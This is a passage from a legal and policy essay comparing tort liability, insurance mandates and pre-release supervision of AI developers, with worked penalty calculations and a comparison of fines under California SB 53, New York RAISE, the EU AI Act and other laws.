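For harms too large to pay for, he relied on large punitive damages after smaller accidents. He acknowledged that juries would find the risk of a catastrophe hard to estimate, but said regulators have the same problem. Regulators must decide how strict to be before a system fails, while a jury has seen how it failed. He is right that supervision does not avoid the problem, but a jury has better information only because somebody has already been hurt. Waiting for that information is a poor choice if the first accident could be the catastrophe.

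He also argued that regulators can require established precautions but are badly placed to make companies invent better ones. Strict liability rewards any precaution that reduces harm, including those no rule mentions. Kretschmer and colleagues suggest that the draft AI Act's requirement for people to oversee high-risk systems could fail, because such systems may produce too many results for anyone to check, and a sample may not contain the rare dangerous one. This is a stronger argument against prescribing detailed methods than against requiring a developer to investigate a danger and show what it did.

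Weil saw a role for rules made in advance. He wanted legislatures to settle the liability rules early, because a developer's behaviour depends on what it expects to pay. He would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, which he admitted was "a bit of a hybrid" with regulation. A developer could not deploy a model until an insurer agreed to cover it or investors provided enough capital.

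Weil conceded that some problems might need direct regulation. For instance, companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign government. Some harms also result from a chain of causes too long for a lawsuit. If Meta published a model, Chinese companies learned from it, and OpenAI responded by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil therefore thought some regulation of published models might be justified.

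The two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest, since both would use lawsuits and prevent some releases in advance. They differed mainly over who should decide how much testing is enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues would give that decision to a public authority, while Weil would give it to the developer and its insurer. Under Weil's plan, a developer with enough capital to insure itself could therefore release a model without doing any particular assessment.

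### Ramakrishnan's change of view

In September 2024, four months after the Lawfare article, Ramakrishnan moved closer to Weil's position, writing in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He argued that highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, and that researchers understood so little about AI safety that detailed regulation might be premature.

By 2026 Ramakrishnan considered pre-release rules "urgently required". He still thinks researchers understand AI safety poorly, but says "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging". He cites Anthropic's claim in April 2026 that one of its models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic was describing its own product, but the claim concerns the ability that a cyber evaluation is meant to detect.

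His other reasons concern how liability affects developers. Governments and the public depend on developers, who have most of the expertise, to discover the risks of their own models, but lawsuits give developers a reason not to look for them. In a June 2026 draft, Ramakrishnan called liability by itself "actively perverse" in some respects. Liability also fails to deter harms that would bankrupt a developer, and a developer close to bankruptcy may take larger risks to survive.

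He still defends negligence as the best basis for lawsuits against AI developers. But he now also wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce the risks they create, with officials or independent firms checking that they do it competently. This answers part of his concern from 2024, because a duty to investigate would let the tests change, whereas a rule that named particular tests could soon be out of date. The duty would be vaguer, however, so supervisors would need enough expertise to recognise a poor investigation.

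### How large must a penalty be?

A supervisor also needs a penalty that makes compliance cheaper than skipping the assessment. In Ramakrishnan's example, strict liability gives a developer with $5 billion in assets a total expected cost of $60 million under the basic safety regime and $205 million under the comprehensive one. A penalty for not adopting the comprehensive regime would therefore have to cost it more than:

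$205 million − $60 million = $145 million

If adopting the comprehensive regime freed the developer from all liability, the figure would be $140 million, because the regime itself costs $200 million.

The developer could pay a $145 million penalty, which is less than 3% of its assets, but no court could collect $200 billion from it. The state could also collect the penalty before any harm occurred.

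These figures assume that the state always discovers the omission. If it discovers one omission in four, the penalty must exceed $580 million. If it discovers one in 40, the penalty must exceed $5.8 billion, which is more than the developer has. Audits and whistleblower protection can therefore deter omissions as much as a higher maximum fine.

The table shows what it would take for the penalties in existing and proposed laws to exceed $145 million if discovery were certain.

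| Law | What would be necessary |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 146 violations at the maximum penalty |
| New York RAISE and Illinois SB 315 | 50 violations at the maximum penalties |
| EU AI Act | Worldwide annual turnover above about $4.8 billion |
| Proposed US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 146 days at the minimum daily penalty |

In this example, the American state penalties are too small unless a court counts one missed assessment as dozens of violations. The European maximum, which is $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, would be large enough if the Commission discovered at least one in four missed assessments.

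A supervisor that can keep a model off the market, as the European Commission can, may not need such large fines. If a new model would earn a developer $10 million a day, a delay of 15 days would cost it $150 million in revenue.

The penalty must also cover a developer that does the assessment and ignores the result. Suppose the evaluation itself costs $2 million and the rest of the $200 million pays for safeguards. A $3 million penalty for skipping the evaluation would get the developer to run it, but not to build the safeguards.

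A government could instead tax developers for the risk they create. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, argues that such a tax should only make up for lawsuits that victims never bring. To set the tax, officials have to estimate the expected harm, whereas under liability developers pay for harm that has happened. Officials can set a penalty for a missed assessment with less precise information, because it only has to exceed the cost of complying, and developers that comply pay no penalty. But officials still need some idea of the risk to decide whether a $200 million safety regime is worth requiring.

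### Should approval protect a developer from lawsuits?

Suppose a public supervisor had approved the hospital developer's evaluation before the March release. The developer might argue that it had done what the government asked and that the patient should not be able to sue. A legislature could make approval a complete defence, rather than just evidence of reasonable care.

The argument for protecting developers from liability is that lawsuits on top of regulation might discourage useful releases. This argument is strongest for products that benefit the public far more than they benefit their makers. Protection would also give developers a reason to cooperate with the supervisor, and it would remove the risk of a jury deciding years later that the approved evaluation was too short.

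However, full protection would remove the benefit of combining the two systems. In the first row of Shavell's table, the regulator could set a minimum of $70 because lawsuits made the most dangerous companies spend about $89. If spending $70 protected a company from lawsuits, no company would spend more, and the regulator would have to raise the minimum back to $86.12. A legislature that protects approved developers should therefore require a more demanding assessment than it would if they could still be sued.

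Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that protection could also freeze safety practices while researchers are still learning what works. Suppose the supervisor approved the model in February and the developer discovered a new way to misuse it in June. A developer with permanent protection would have less reason to add a safeguard before the September attack. The legislature could reduce this problem by protecting only decisions the supervisor had examined, and by ending protection if the developer learned of a new danger or had withheld information. It could also reduce the damages approved developers owe instead of abolishing them.

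Protection from liability is worth most to the developers that liability influences most. In Ramakrishnan's example, a 0.1% risk of catastrophe remains under the comprehensive regime. The expected cost of liability for that risk is only $5 million for a developer with $5 billion, but $200 million for one that could pay the full $200 billion. Protection is therefore a weak incentive for the smaller developer to comply. It would give the larger one a much stronger reason to seek approval, but would also remove its financial reason to reduce the remaining risk.

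### What lawsuits can reveal

Lawsuits can also reveal information that a supervisor has missed. A plaintiff can demand internal emails and question employees about why a company skipped a test, and this evidence may help the state seek a penalty. Ramakrishnan cites research which found that private lawyers' investigations have helped start car safety recalls. He also cites a review of several studies which found that the damage litigation does to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses.

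Information from lawsuits usually comes late, because someone must first be harmed and find a lawyer. A settlement may also end the case before the public sees the documents. Lawsuits can't replace inspections, but plaintiffs have a reason to investigate even when the supervisor is short of staff or too close to the industry.

A supervisor can also provide information for a lawsuit. If it kept records of each required assessment, the patient could ask for them instead of reconstructing the evaluation years later. Developers might then tell the supervisor as little as possible. The supervisor would need the power to demand the raw results and punish a developer that withheld them, because a summary written by the developer's lawyers would be of little use.

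### Where no supervisor exists

Tort law applies to new technology without waiting for a legislature or agency to act, so it can cover dangers that the statutes leave out. For example, SB 53 does not seem to require developers to assess whether a model could help a human hacker, but the patient could still argue that a careful developer would have done so.

A legislature can strengthen such claims without creating a supervisor. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill, S0358, that was then before a state senate committee. The bill would make developers pay for injuries to people who were not using the model, if a human who did what the model did would have committed a negligent or intentional wrong. The patient was not a user, and a person who knowingly wrote malware for a criminal would probably have committed such a wrong. The patient might therefore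 win without proving that the developer had skipped an evaluation.

This would improve her chance of compensation, but nobody would have checked the model in March. Without a supervisor, a developer can decide that no evaluation is necessary, and a court may take years to rule that it was wrong.
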